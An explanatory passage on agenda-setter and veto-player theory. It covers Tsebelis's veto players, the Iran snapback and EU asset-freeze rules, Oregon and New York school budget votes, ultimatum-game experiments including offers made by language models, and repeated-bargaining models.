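*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) gives a French example of when an extra veto matters. The Socialist president François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority in parliament, and the government tried to act by ordinance, which required his signature. He refused to sign, so the government passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. If he had belonged to the majority, his signature would have been a formality. As it was, his refusal delayed the measures but did not stop them.

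The idea extends to decisions about several things at once. If the decision is how much to spend on schools and on roads, each possible outcome is a point on a plane. A veto player that judges outcomes only by their distance from its ideal will accept everything inside a circle centered on the ideal and passing through the fallback. The winset is the area where all the circles overlap. If three players' ideals form a triangle and the fallback lies inside it, the circles have no area in common, because any move from the fallback takes the outcome further from at least one ideal.

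Tsebelis drew the American president, House and Senate as the corners of such a triangle. Each chamber is a group whose majority can shift from one bill to the next, which leaves room for small changes even when the fallback is inside the triangle. He thought this explained why Bill Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed while smaller reforms later passed.

Removing vetoes should have the opposite effect. Until 1987 the governments of the European Community normally decided by unanimity, so each was a veto player. The Single European Act then introduced voting by qualified majority, a large majority short of unanimity. Tsebelis notes that hundreds of laws followed and the single market was complete within five years. The timing fits his theory, but the governments that gave up their vetoes presumably already wanted a single market.

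His more systematic evidence comes from laws on working time and working conditions in parliamentary democracies. Countries with many veto players passed significant laws less often than countries with few, especially when the veto players were far apart, but they passed more laws in total, mostly minor ones. The theory firmly predicts only that many veto players with distant ideals should prevent large changes, since a government with only one veto player may still choose to change nothing.

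Tsebelis mostly predicts how far policy can move rather than which outcome will replace the fallback, because researchers often don't know exactly what the proposer wants. A reviewer for the Independent Institute complained that his book ignores the obvious connection with Romer and Rosenthal. The two approaches fit together because the winset contains the offers that could pass, and the proposer chooses among them.

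Tsebelis argues that the proposer in presidential systems is usually the legislature, despite the name, because it writes the final text and the president can only sign or veto it. In parliamentary systems, the government usually controls the text. President Clinton could put health care at the center of public debate, but once his draft reached Congress, committees rewrote it in so many contradictory ways that he had no bill left to defend.

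### When the right to propose is shared

More than one party can have the power to make proposals. In *Proposal rights, veto rights, and political bargaining*, McCarty (2000) built a model in which any member of a group might make the next offer and members may differ in how hard their vetoes are to override. He found that proposal rights and veto rights interact, so a researcher who studies either alone can misjudge its effect.

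Suppose two people must agree on how to divide a dollar, and neither gets anything until they do. In each round, a lottery picks one of them to make an offer. If the other refuses, they go to another round, and both dislike waiting equally. The proposer offers just enough that the other person gains nothing by waiting. As a result, each person's expected share equals their chance of being picked to make the offer, so someone with a one-in-ten chance can expect a tenth of the dollar.

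Someone who never makes an offer can expect nothing, despite having the same absolute veto as before. Refusing brings only another offer from the same person, who never has a reason to be generous. Wikisum's *McCarty*, a set of graduate-student notes on the article, gives the general result that vetoes stop mattering when proposal rights are extremely unequal, and adds that a veto is most useful to someone patient enough to use it. All this depends on everyone having a fallback of zero. Someone who already had 60 cents and could keep it by refusing would not need proposal rights to protect it.

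It can also be hard to tell whether a body has the right to propose or only a veto. Tsebelis and Moser disagreed about which of these the European Parliament had under the "cooperation procedure" of 1987. The European Commission drafted a law and the Council, where the national governments vote, adopted it. In a second round, the Parliament could propose amendments. If the Commission endorsed them, the Council could accept them by qualified majority but could change them only by unanimity.

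Tsebelis had argued in 1994 that this made the Parliament a "conditional agenda setter". Suppose five governments want an environmental standard set at 10, 30, 40, 50 and 60 respectively, the fallback is 0, and a law needs four votes to pass. Four of the five would accept a standard as high as 60, so a Parliament that wants 80 can propose 60. The governments that prefer a lower figure can't substitute one, because the government whose ideal is 60 would refuse. If the Commission has endorsed the proposal, the other governments in effect face a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

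According to König and Pöter (2001), Moser thought the Parliament had only a conditional veto, which left the real power with the Commission. If the Parliament rejects a law outright, the Council can still pass it unanimously. The Parliament can therefore at best push the Commission toward something that every government prefers to the fallback. In the example, the government whose ideal is 10 would accept a standard of at most 20, so threatening a veto doesn't help a Parliament that wants 80.

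Tsebelis (1996) objected in a reply, *More on the European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter*, that Moser had assumed a single dimension and complete information. He also said that Moser's model gave the Parliament no role before the second round, although it had offered thousands of amendments and the other institutions had accepted most of them in the first round. Those amendments are good evidence that the model left something out, but weaker evidence that the Parliament had power, because the Commission and the Council may have accepted amendments that they already liked or that corrected their own mistakes. König and Pöter cite Crombez, who held that the right to amend gave the Parliament no more power than a non-binding opinion unless, for instance, it was better informed than the other institutions.

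### Laws that reverse the default

The fallback is usually the status quo. Tsebelis acknowledges that "default outcome" would be more accurate, since the rules can provide for something else. Under a sunset law, for example, vetoing the renewal of an arrangement can end it, whereas a veto used to protect it.

In July 2015 the Security Council unanimously endorsed the nuclear agreement with Iran in resolution 2231 and prepared to lift the UN sanctions, as the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) records. Russia and China both voted for the resolution, and either could normally have vetoed any later attempt to restore the sanctions. But under the resolution's "snapback" provision, if a party to the agreement notified the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments, the sanctions would return after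 30 days unless the Council adopted a new resolution to continue the relief.

Britain, France and Germany gave that notice at the end of August 2025, weeks before resolution 2231 was due to expire. On September 19 the Council voted on a draft to continue the relief. Mishra (2025) explains in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* that the draft needed nine votes in favor. Only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it, while nine members voted against and two abstained. The American representative pointed out that the old sanctions would now return without further action by the Council, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later Russia and China tried to extend the agreement for six months and lost by the same margin, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails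 to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports. The sanctions came back that weekend.

Russia and China still had their vetoes, but they could not block the sanctions because no new resolution was needed to restore them. Even if they had found nine votes for a resolution to continue relief, Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed it. Under resolution 2231, Britain or France alone could therefore restore the sanctions by giving notice and then vetoing continued relief. This resembles Coleman's fire alarm, which any one person could set off without the others being able to prevent it.

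Russia and China may have had good reason to accept such a rule in 2015. The sanctions were already in force, and the Western powers could have kept them by vetoing any relief. A government that wanted Iran free of sanctions was better off with relief that might end than with no relief.

The snapback gave Britain and France control over the sanctions, but not over what Iran did. The British representative said that her country had offered to extend resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with nuclear inspectors, dealt with concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran did not do enough to satisfy Britain and France, so the sanctions returned. Carrying them out still depended on others, and some analysts cited by Security Council Report (2025) expected Russia and China to obstruct the committee and expert panel that would oversee the sanctions.

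A few months later, the European Union reversed a default for the Russian central bank assets it had frozen after the invasion of Ukraine. Under the sanctions rules, all 27 governments had to renew the freeze every six months. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained that one refusal would have forced the return of the assets to Russia. A government that wanted to release the assets had directive power over them, because the fallback was the outcome it wanted. That risk became pressing when the Union discussed using the assets to finance loans to Ukraine.

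In December 2025 the governments adopted a new rule by majority vote. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) prohibits any transfer of the central bank's assets and does not require governments to renew the ban every six months. Its preamble calls the ban temporary and says the Council should end it when Russia has stopped the war, has paid Ukraine sufficient reparations and no longer poses a serious risk to Europe's economy. To end the ban, the Council would have to amend the regulation on a proposal from the Commission.

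The table compares the rules for both cases.

| Decision | What follows if no proposal passes | Who can cause that |
|---|---|---|
| New UN sanctions, ordinary procedure | No sanctions | Any permanent member, or any seven members who don't vote yes |
| Continued relief for Iran, after a snapback notice | Sanctions return | Any permanent member, or any seven members who don't vote yes |
| Renewal of the EU freeze, old rule | Russia gets its assets back | Any one of 27 governments |
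| Ending the EU transfer ban, new rule | The assets stay where they are | The Commission, or enough governments to block a qualified majority |

The European Union's governments changed both the voting rule and the question being voted on, whereas in the Security Council only the question changed. A single EU government can no longer free the assets, and the Commission can now keep them frozen by not proposing their release. This also left Russia worse off, because it used to need only one friendly government to refuse renewal and now needs the Commission and a qualified majority to support release.

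The governments' right to make this change is disputed. They relied on Article 122 of the EU's treaty, which permits emergency economic measures by qualified majority, whereas foreign policy generally requires unanimity. The European Commission argued in its proposal that the ban protects the Union's economic stability and so has a different aim from the sanctions. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) counters that the ban is mainly foreign policy and exceeds the Union's powers under that article. The Russian central bank has asked an EU court to annul the regulation, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). If the bank wins and the governments find no other legal basis, the freeze will again depend on unanimous renewal, and any one government will be able to end it.

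## Evidence from school budgets and bargaining experiments

The setter model predicts that voters will approve a larger budget when the fallback is worse. To test this, researchers need many places where a single body makes the proposals and where the fallbacks differ for reasons unrelated to what voters currently want. Oregon's school districts came unusually close to meeting these conditions. Only the local board could put a school budget on the ballot. The fallback was the amount a district could raise without a vote, which derived from its 1916 tax base, so a superintendent in 1971 could not lower it to pressure voters.

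Districts' fallback budgets also varied widely. Portland's was so high that its board usually held no vote, according to Romer, Rosenthal and Munley's *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1987). Many other districts had fallback budgets too small to run their schools.

However, these fallbacks were not random. A town that taxed itself heavily for schools in 1916 may still have wanted good schools in 1971. Its large fallback would then coincide with a large budget for reasons outside the model, which would hide some of the effect the model predicts. Researchers could adjust for incomes and tax costs, but they had no direct measure of how much a town cared about its schools.

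### The threat of closed schools

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 Oregon districts that held budget elections in 1971. The average district proposed to spend $957 per student, including $229 in state aid. If voters rejected the proposal, it could still spend $258 per student from local sources, plus the aid. Ladha and colleagues estimated how much voters would want to spend from family income, the number of students per family, and the cost to a typical household of an extra dollar per student. They then measured how far the fallback moved proposals away from the estimated amount.

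They expected proposed spending to jump once the fallback dropped below a threshold, rather than change smoothly. A district needs a certain amount of money to open its schools. If the fallback is below that amount, a refusal closes the schools, and lowering the fallback further does not make the threat any worse. They estimated this threshold at $211 per student, give or take about $38. Districts with fallbacks just below it proposed about 14 percent more spending than similar districts just above it. They estimated that family incomes would have had to be about 19 percent higher to have the same effect.

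The districts at the other end of the range also behaved as the model predicts. A board that wants more money but has no chance of winning a majority should spend all that the law allows without a vote. Romer and colleagues reported that the districts that held no vote spent, as a group, over 99 percent of that limit.

The threshold applied to the fallback that voters perceived, which could be much lower than the actual fallback. State aid was part of the fallback because districts received it whether or not the local budget passed. The average aid was larger than the threshold, so voters who knew about it would have considered nearly every district safe from closure. But voters acted as if they had overlooked about 97 percent of the aid, and the data were also consistent with their having overlooked all of it. Some boards could therefore benefit from a threat of closure that their districts'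 actual finances did not support.

Voters' ignorance of state aid was expensive for taxpayers. Ladha and colleagues estimated that each dollar of aid raised school spending by about a dollar and did not reduce local taxes. Aid raised proposed spending by roughly 30 percent on average. In many districts, voters' ignorance of the aid also made them think the fallback was below the threshold, which added the further 14 percent.

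A later study of Oregon confirmed the effect of the fallback but not that of state aid. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason 1996) examined districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986. It found that large districts used inadequate tax bases and the implied threat of closure to get more spending than the median voter wanted, but used state aid to replace local property taxes almost dollar for dollar. Voters may have learned about the aid by then, or the earlier estimate may have been too high.

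### What the full-information model got wrong

The model predicts that a school board that knows exactly what voters will accept will pass every budget with just over half the vote, because a board that wins easily could have asked for more. In 1971, however, 42 of the 111 Oregon districts lost their first vote. The average yes vote was 53.5 percent, close to the model's prediction, but in a typical district it could be anywhere from 44 to 62 percent.

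Ladha and colleagues attributed many of the losses to misjudgment by the boards. A board that asked for $50 too much per student could expect 44.6 percent of the vote instead of 53.5 percent. They estimated a typical error at about $40, which is small in a budget of $957 but was enough to turn a likely win into a likely loss.

The full-information model also gets the fallback's effect wrong in districts that were safe from closure. It predicts that a higher fallback will lead to a smaller budget, as long as the fallback is below what the median voter wants. But in the 1971 data, budgets were nearly 2 percent higher where the fallback was 10 percent higher. By these estimates, a district with a fallback of about $430, twice the threshold, would propose as much as a district threatened with closure.

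Romer and Rosenthal explained this with a result from their 1979 paper, which showed that when the proposer can't be sure who will turn out to vote, a better fallback can either raise or lower the proposal. It makes voters harder to persuade, but it also makes losing less painful for the board, which can then risk proposing a large budget. Lasting differences in how much towns cared about schools would push the estimate in the same direction. Either way, the 1971 data support a narrower claim than the model makes. The threat of closing the schools raised budgets, but there is no sign that each dollar taken off the fallback raised them further.

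The boards that lost in 1971 also trimmed their budgets surprisingly little. Of the 42 that lost, 16 put the same budget to a second vote, three asked for slightly more, and only 10 cut their proposal by more than 2 percent. Yet all 42 districts eventually passed a budget, 25 of them on the second try. In May 1984, by contrast, Oregon voters approved only 15 of 105 school levies. A state official explained in Education Week's *Grades Are Skewed* (1984) that residents tended to vote no the first time, which forced districts to trim their budgets for the next ballot.

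If the proposals barely changed between elections, the way people voted must have changed. Romer and Rosenthal had found in a larger sample that turnout was higher in the election that passed a budget than in the first one. Ladha and colleagues pointed to a Michigan district where a budget lost and then passed unchanged after more women with school-age children voted. In some Oregon districts, the number of no votes fell even though turnout rose a lot, which suggests that some people switched sides as closure came nearer. Rejecting a budget could therefore help the board by making the fallback seem more real to voters.

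### New York's milder fallback

New York required every school district outside the cities to put its budget to a vote at least once a year. If voters rejected it, the district could adopt a "contingency" budget, which kept the schools open but might cut activities such as interscholastic sports. New York boards therefore had much less to threaten voters with than many Oregon boards did.

Romer and colleagues studied 544 of these districts in the 1975–76 school year. The table compares their votes with those in Oregon.

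| Vote | Oregon districts voting, 1971 | Passed | New York districts voting, 1975–76 | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 111 | 69 | 544 | 402 |
| Second | 42 | 25 | 120 | 65 |
| Third | 17 | 13 | 24 | 16 |
| Fourth | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Every Oregon district in the sample kept holding votes until it passed a budget. In New York, 60 districts gave up and used the contingency budget, 22 of them after a single defeat. These 60 districts did not spend noticeably less than the districts that passed a budget. One would expect this if the contingency budget was usually close to what the median voter wanted, because the board would then gain little from controlling the proposal.

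Larger districts won less support for their budgets. Romer and colleagues calculated that an otherwise average district with 500 students would win about 65 percent of the vote on its budget. The expected share fell to 50 percent with about 6,900 students and to 44 percent with 20,000. A board that wins 65 percent of the vote has probably not asked for the most it could get, so small districts seemed to propose roughly what their voters wanted, while large districts looked more like budget maximizers. A district with 10,000 students also spent nearly 10 percent more per student than a similar one with 1,000.

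But large districts also contain more varied voters. A board can win easily in a small town where people all want about the same budget, while a board in a big suburb could propose exactly what its median voter wants and still face many opponents on both sides. Romer and colleagues tried to separate these explanations and concluded that district size mainly reflected how varied the voters were. They couldn't observe the fallback in districts that never used it, which made the explanations harder to tell apart. The contrast between large and small districts is therefore only weak evidence about what officials want.

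The second votes are better evidence. They were close to 50 percent in districts of every size, and a district's share in the first vote was a poor guide to its share in the second. A board that sincerely wanted to give the median voter the right budget, and found that it had asked for too much, should have come back with a budget most people liked and won comfortably. Romer and colleagues suggested that the boards that lost were mostly playing "hardball", and kept asking for about as much as they thought they could get.

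### Oregon changes the fallback

Any comparison between districts can confuse the effect of the fallback with the effects of other differences between towns. Comparing the same towns before and after the fallback changes reduces this problem. Oregon made such a change in May 1987, when 56 percent of its voters approved the safety net, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*.

Corcoran and colleagues used this reform to test the setter model again, three decades after it took effect. Before 1987, the fallback in these elections was often zero or very low. From 1987 through 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending, with no adjustment for inflation. The reform should have weakened proposers considerably if their power had depended on the threat of a bad fallback, but made little difference if it had come mainly from control of the ballot, which they kept.

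In the model, a safety net of this kind should slow the growth of budgets rather than reverse it. In the five-voter town from earlier, the median voter wants to spend $5 million but would accept up to $10 million to avoid having no schools. Suppose the board has already won a $10 million budget when the safety net takes effect. The fallback is then $10 million. The median voter still prefers $5 million but cannot propose it, so the budget stays at $10 million.

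A few years later, inflation has raised everyone's ideal budget by a tenth, so the median voter wants $5.5 million. The board could have asked for $11 million under the old rule, but under the new one it cannot get more than $10 million, because a majority would prefer last year's budget to anything larger. Inflation slowly reduces what $10 million can buy.

The safety net would matter more in a town where the last approved budget was close to what voters wanted. If that budget was $5 million and the median voter now wants $5.5 million, the board can get $6 million. Without the safety net, it could get $11 million. In both towns the ballot is the same as before, and still only the board can make a proposal.

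Corcoran and colleagues found that proposers lost leverage sharply when only the fallback changed and they kept all their other powers. This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism. It also fits the weaker leverage of school boards in New York, where rejecting a budget had never closed schools.

The reform was also an imperfect experiment. It reached every Oregon district at once, so its effect could be confused with that of anything else that changed in the state in the late 1980s. Districts that already had an adequate tax base offer some protection against this, since the safety net changed little for them. Voters also chose the reform themselves. Those who were tired of large levies and closed schools may have been more willing both to approve a safety net and to reject the next budget, which would make the rejections look like an effect of the reform.

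School boards could also influence the new fallback. The old one depended on a tax base from 1916, but the new one depended on the last budget that voters approved, so a board that won a large increase one year would have a higher fallback the next. This could make an increase more valuable to the board than its effect on a single year's budget, and three years may be too short to see how boards would use this influence.

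Voters soon had a chance to raise the fallback further. In 1989, 100 of Oregon's 303 districts had no tax base and had to ask voters for money every year, according to Education Week. A proposed amendment would have given them permanent tax bases and let their taxes rise by up to 6 percent a year without a vote. It won 41 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)*. Two years earlier, most voters had been willing to guarantee schools the money they already had, but they did not want to guarantee increases. The two results fit Romer and Rosenthal's argument for a modest guaranteed budget rather than a generous one.

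### Refusals in the laboratory

School budget elections don't show why voters reject a proposal. The board may have asked for more than voters would accept, or voters may have hoped for a better offer at the next vote. Some may have been angry at being given such a choice. In a laboratory experiment, researchers can remove the first two reasons by telling the players exactly what each outcome is worth and allowing only one offer.

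Eavey and Miller tested agenda control in the laboratory in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control: Imposition or Bargaining?* (1984). Under imposition, the proposer picks its favorite among the outcomes that a majority prefers to the fallback, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Under bargaining, voters get better terms because they can refuse the proposal. The results favored bargaining. Controlling the agenda gave the proposer an advantage, but not enough to get its favorite among the outcomes a majority would accept.

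The ultimatum game gives a simpler test, because the two players only have to divide a sum of money. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced it in 1982. One player proposes a split, and if the other refuses it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about their own earnings should therefore accept even a single cent. In practice, responders often refuse offers below about 30 percent of the total.

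Participants set an even higher minimum in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025). On average, the lowest offer they said they would accept from another person was 4.12 out of 10. The average offer to another person was 4.81, so proposers asked for only slightly more than half. If responders had cared only about money, proposers could have asked for nearly everything.

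The prediction that any offer slightly better than the fallback will pass is therefore wrong, at least for small sums. But a small change can fix the model. Suppose a responder would give up as much as $3 to avoid accepting an unfair split. When the players divide $10, the proposer has to offer at least $3, a large share of the total. If the same responder would still give up only $3 when the players divide $1,000, an offer of $4 would pass, and the responder's sense of fairness would barely limit what the proposer could keep.

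Real people will probably give up more than $3 when the sum is larger, but perhaps not a hundred times more. An experiment with 916 participants in India tested this with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sums grew, proposers offered a smaller share and responders became less likely to refuse low offers. Refusing a fifth of the largest sum meant giving up 320 hours' pay, compared with about 20 minutes' pay for the smallest.

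This affects how far the evidence on refusals applies to serious decisions. A responder who will accept a loss to avoid an unfair outcome rejects some proposals that the formula assumes they would accept, so the proposer gets less than the formula predicts. But this difference shrinks as the fallback gets worse. The willingness to refuse is therefore least reliable as a protection when the fallback is very bad, which is when the proposer has the most leverage and the responder most needs protection.

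School budget votes differ somewhat from the ultimatum game. Oregon voters refused budgets even when closed schools were the likely result, a serious loss for families with children. But each voter knows that one vote will rarely decide the election, so voting no may be a way to express anger at little personal risk, whereas a responder in the laboratory who refuses an offer certainly loses the money. Voters could also expect another vote, while the ultimatum game allows only one offer.

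### Offers from machines

If people refuse low offers to punish the person who made them, they might accept the same offers from a machine, which can't be punished by losing earnings. But they might also resent a machine's offer more. Experiments with simple algorithms and, more recently, large language models have found effects in both directions.

Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026) provide the clearest case of people accepting worse terms. Whitehead's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI* describes their experiment, in which participants could accept 10 cents out of a dollar or refuse and leave both sides with nothing. Those who thought the offer came from an AI were significantly more likely to accept it. Vijayakumar and colleagues linked this to a belief that AI is rational, which led people to think about the offer in a more calculating way.

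Other experiments have found little or no difference between how people bargain with humans and with machines. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues compared human opponents with several kinds of algorithm, including one that imitated people and one that maximized its gains. Participants generally treated them all alike. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people bargain with a GPT-based agent over how to split 100 points, and both sides got nothing if three offers were rejected. People accepted unfair offers from the agent about as often as from other people.

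A few results go the other way. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, the lowest offer people would accept rose from 4.12 to 4.17 when ChatGPT made the offer on behalf of another participant. That difference is statistically detectable among the roughly 1,900 people compared, but too small to restrain a proposer much. Fu and colleagues also describe a repeated ultimatum game that Borthakur and colleagues ran in 2025, in which people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person.

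Part of the disagreement may come from what happens to the machine's share. Fu and colleagues found that people were significantly more willing to accept an agent's unfair offers when its earnings could go to another participant. This would be odd if people refused offers only to punish, because there was now someone to punish. They may have been reluctant to take money from a person who hadn't made the offer. A company that uses an AI to make its offers might benefit from the same reluctance, although people may feel less sympathy for a company than for another participant.

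Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,505 Americans how socially appropriate it would be to refuse various splits offered by a person or a language model. They paid participants extra for matching the most common answer, so that the ratings would reflect shared norms rather than private tastes. Overall, participants considered it more appropriate to refuse a language model's offer than a person's. The difference came from generous offers, which gave the responder more than half. For offers of 4 out of 10 or less, there was no reliable difference. These ratings therefore give no reason to expect people to feel freer to refuse a stingy offer because a machine made it.

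People behave more consistently when they make offers to machines than when they receive offers from them. In the study by Dvorak and colleagues, participants offered 4.53 out of 10 when ChatGPT would decide whether to accept and 4.81 when a person would. Fu and colleagues also found that people offered less to an AI agent than to a person.

The same thing happens when people only think they are facing a machine. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), groups of three divided 12 points, and any two players could settle the division. All 2,234 participants were human, but the screen labeled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, players labeled as AI earned about 18 percent less. When people labeled as human faced one opponent of each kind, their opening proposals gave 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Most of the earnings gap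 came from "AI" players getting worse terms in the agreements they were part of, rather than from being left out of agreements.

These players were weak partly because the others could reach an agreement without them. Any two players could make a deal, so nobody had a monopoly on proposals. A machine that made the only offer would be in a much stronger position, even if people disliked dealing with it.

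How much an AI would then ask for depends on the model. In *How does AI Distribute the pie*, Araujo and Uhlig found that some language models maximize their own earnings in the ultimatum game, some behave like people, and some offer the other side a large share. The generous offers reflected the risk of refusal rather than kindness. If so, a model of this kind might offer less to someone who would have to accept.

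Most of these experiments involved small sums. Participants who accepted 10 cents gave up very little pride, and those who refused lost only 10 cents. The experiments with machine proposers have not yet repeated the Indian test, in which refusing could cost several months' wages.

Some commercial bargaining experiments come closer to a case where one side has more to lose. Fu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which human retailers negotiated prices and quantities with suppliers played by language models. In most versions, the results were similar to those of bargaining between people. But the language models got higher wholesale prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

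## Repeated offers and divided voters

The council in the school-budget example voted only once. A real council could hold out for a better offer, and a real superintendent could ask for more after a proposal passed. Whether this changes the outcome depends largely on whether the responder is one party or several.

### One responder, many offers

*Rethinking Political Bargaining* (Primo 2002) models a single proposer who can make repeated offers to a single responder. The fallback applies until they agree, and whatever they agree on then stays in force. With full information, the outcome is the same as in Romer and Rosenthal's one-offer model, regardless of the number of periods or how patient either side is.

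Suppose again that the fallback is $20 million, the council wants $40 million and the superintendent wants $70 million, but the superintendent can now make one offer this year and another next year. If there is no deal this year, the council will accept $60 million next year, as before, because that is no worse for it than the fallback. A council that refuses this year is therefore $20 million away from its ideal in both years, and it does just as well by accepting $60 million now. Cameron and McCarty, who give this argument, note that patience only changes how much weight the council puts on next year, when it will be equally far from its ideal whether it accepts or refuses now. The same argument applies to any number of earlier years.

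If there is no final year, the council might vow to refuse anything above $50 million. But waiting for that offer would mean spending a year at $20 million, so the council would accept slightly more than $50 million today. The superintendent knows this and asks for that amount. The same argument applies to every figure below $60 million.

In many repeated games, players can sustain almost any agreement by threatening to punish whoever departs from it. Primo argued that such threats fail here because either side can keep the fallback in place on its own, the proposer by offering nothing and the responder by refusing. This implies that term limits may do little to weaken a president's veto, since it doesn't matter how long the president could hold out.

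The Oregon school boards that asked for the same budget again after losing in 1971 partly fit this pattern, but in Primo's model the voters would have accepted the first offer. The result depends on full information. Without it, the proposer can learn something from a refusal.

### Voters who protect one another

Many laws stay in force until somebody replaces them, so each accepted offer becomes the fallback for the next one. This makes no difference to the council. Once it has accepted $60 million, the superintendent would like $70 million, but the council prefers $60 million and refuses.

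Repeated offers can make a large difference when several voters are dividing something, because the proposer can win one voter's support at another's expense. Diermeier and Fong (2011) found in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* that the chance to reopen a decision can weaken such a proposer, because voters start to protect one another.

In Diermeier and Fong's main example, a legislature of three divides 10 units of benefits by majority vote. The first member makes all the proposals and also votes. The fallback gives the proposer 3 units, the second member 3 and the third member 4. If the proposer could make only one offer, it would be 7, 3 and 0. The second member would lose nothing and vote yes, giving the proposer a majority without the third member.

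Now suppose the proposer can reopen the division at any time. Once the third member has nothing, they have nothing to lose by voting for a division of 10, 0 and 0. The second member foresees this and refuses the first offer. The proposer can get at most 4, through a division of 4, 3 and 3.

The second member protects the third purely out of self-interest, since the proposer could win the vote of a colleague with nothing left by offering very little. This motive limits the protection. The second member lets the third drop from 4 units to 3, because at 3 the proposer would still have to offer the third at least as much as the second to win a vote.

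In a three-member legislature, a proposer that can keep making offers can gain at most the difference between the other two members' fallback shares. If the fallback gives the proposer 0 and the others 5 each, the proposer gets nothing, but it would have gotten 5 from a single final offer. The proposer would be better off if it could promise never to reopen the question.

The protection need not cover everybody. Diermeier and Fong (2008), in a draft of the same paper, considered five members dividing $10, who would get $0, $1, $2, $3 and $4 if no proposal passed. With only one offer, the proposer would get $7. If the proposer is likely to have further chances to make offers, one possible outcome is that the proposer gets $4, three members get $2 each, and the fifth, who started with the most, gets nothing. The three members with $2 protect one another, because if one of them lost the money,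 the proposer could ally with that member and the fifth and take the rest.

The theory predicts that a long-serving proposer will have more power over decisions that are hard to reverse, such as joining a currency union, than over taxes or pensions. The paper does not test this. The 2008 draft cites Brian Knight's finding that, for American transportation projects, the power to propose was valuable but less so than the standard theory predicted. Laboratory experiments had found the same. Mutual protection could explain these results, but so could the dislike of unfair offers seen in ultimatum games.

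The result also requires that the benefits come in indivisible units and that the proposer not choose its allies at random. The draft describes other equilibria (sets of strategies where nobody gains by changing only their own) in which the proposer does randomize and eventually takes almost everything. These equilibria disappear if the members first vote on whether to reopen the matter.

### How a proposer can take everything

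*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from similar assumptions. Its proposer also makes every offer and cannot commit to future ones, each accepted offer becomes the next fallback, and the voters look ahead. But there is a known last round, and only the outcome that survives it takes effect. If the problem is "manipulable", then given enough rounds the proposer gets its favorite outcome, or as close to it as one likes, from any starting point.

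A problem is manipulable if, for every outcome except the proposer's favorite, some other outcome is better for both the proposer and a majority of the voters. Dividing money is manipulable because if any voter has money, the proposer can propose taking it, keeping some and giving the rest to the other voters, which benefits everyone except that voter.

Suppose Dora, Emil and Faye vote on how to divide $10, and two votes are enough to pass an offer. The proposer has no vote. The fallback gives Dora $5, Emil $3, Faye $2 and the proposer nothing. A voter who will end up with the same amount either way votes yes.

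As before, we can work backward from the last round. If only one round remained, the proposer would take Dora's $5 with the votes of Emil and Faye, who would lose nothing. If two rounds remained, the proposer could take Emil's $3 as well. Dora would not object, because she would lose her money in the last round even if the first of the two offers failed. With three rounds, the proposer can take Faye's $2 too, because Dora and Emil expect to end up with nothing whatever they do.

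The table shows the three rounds. Each entry lists the dollars for Dora, Emil, Faye and the proposer, in that order.

| Round | Fallback before the vote | Offer | Final division if it passes | Final division if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 0, 3, 2, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 2, 8 |
| 2 | 0, 3, 2, 5 | 0, 0, 2, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 2, 8 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 2, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 2, 8 |

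Every vote is effectively a choice between the same two final divisions, which differ only in whether Faye keeps her $2. Dora and Emil vote yes each time, and Dora does so even on the offer that takes her own $5. Faye votes no each time, including on the first offer, which leaves her $2 alone, because she foresees that she would lose the $2 later if it passed.

Dora and Emil vote yes even though they have nothing at stake, which may seem suspicious. The proposer can't win their votes with an extra cent in the first round, because they know the proposer would take it back later. Ali and colleagues assume that a voter who is indifferent between two final outcomes breaks the tie the same way in every round. They also describe an equilibrium without this assumption, in which indifferent voters side with the proposer only in the last two rounds. The proposer then gets $8 of the $10, however many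 rounds there are.

Another of their examples has no ties at all. Three voters choose among four plans, and everyone has a strict ranking.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | W | X | Y | Z |
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The fallback is Z. With one round, the proposer gets Y, the only plan that a majority prefers to Z. With two rounds it gets X, and with three it gets W, even though all three voters prefer Z to W. In the first of the three rounds, the proposer offers Y, and the voters know that accepting it will eventually lead to W and refusing it to X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so the offer passes.

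### How many rounds it takes

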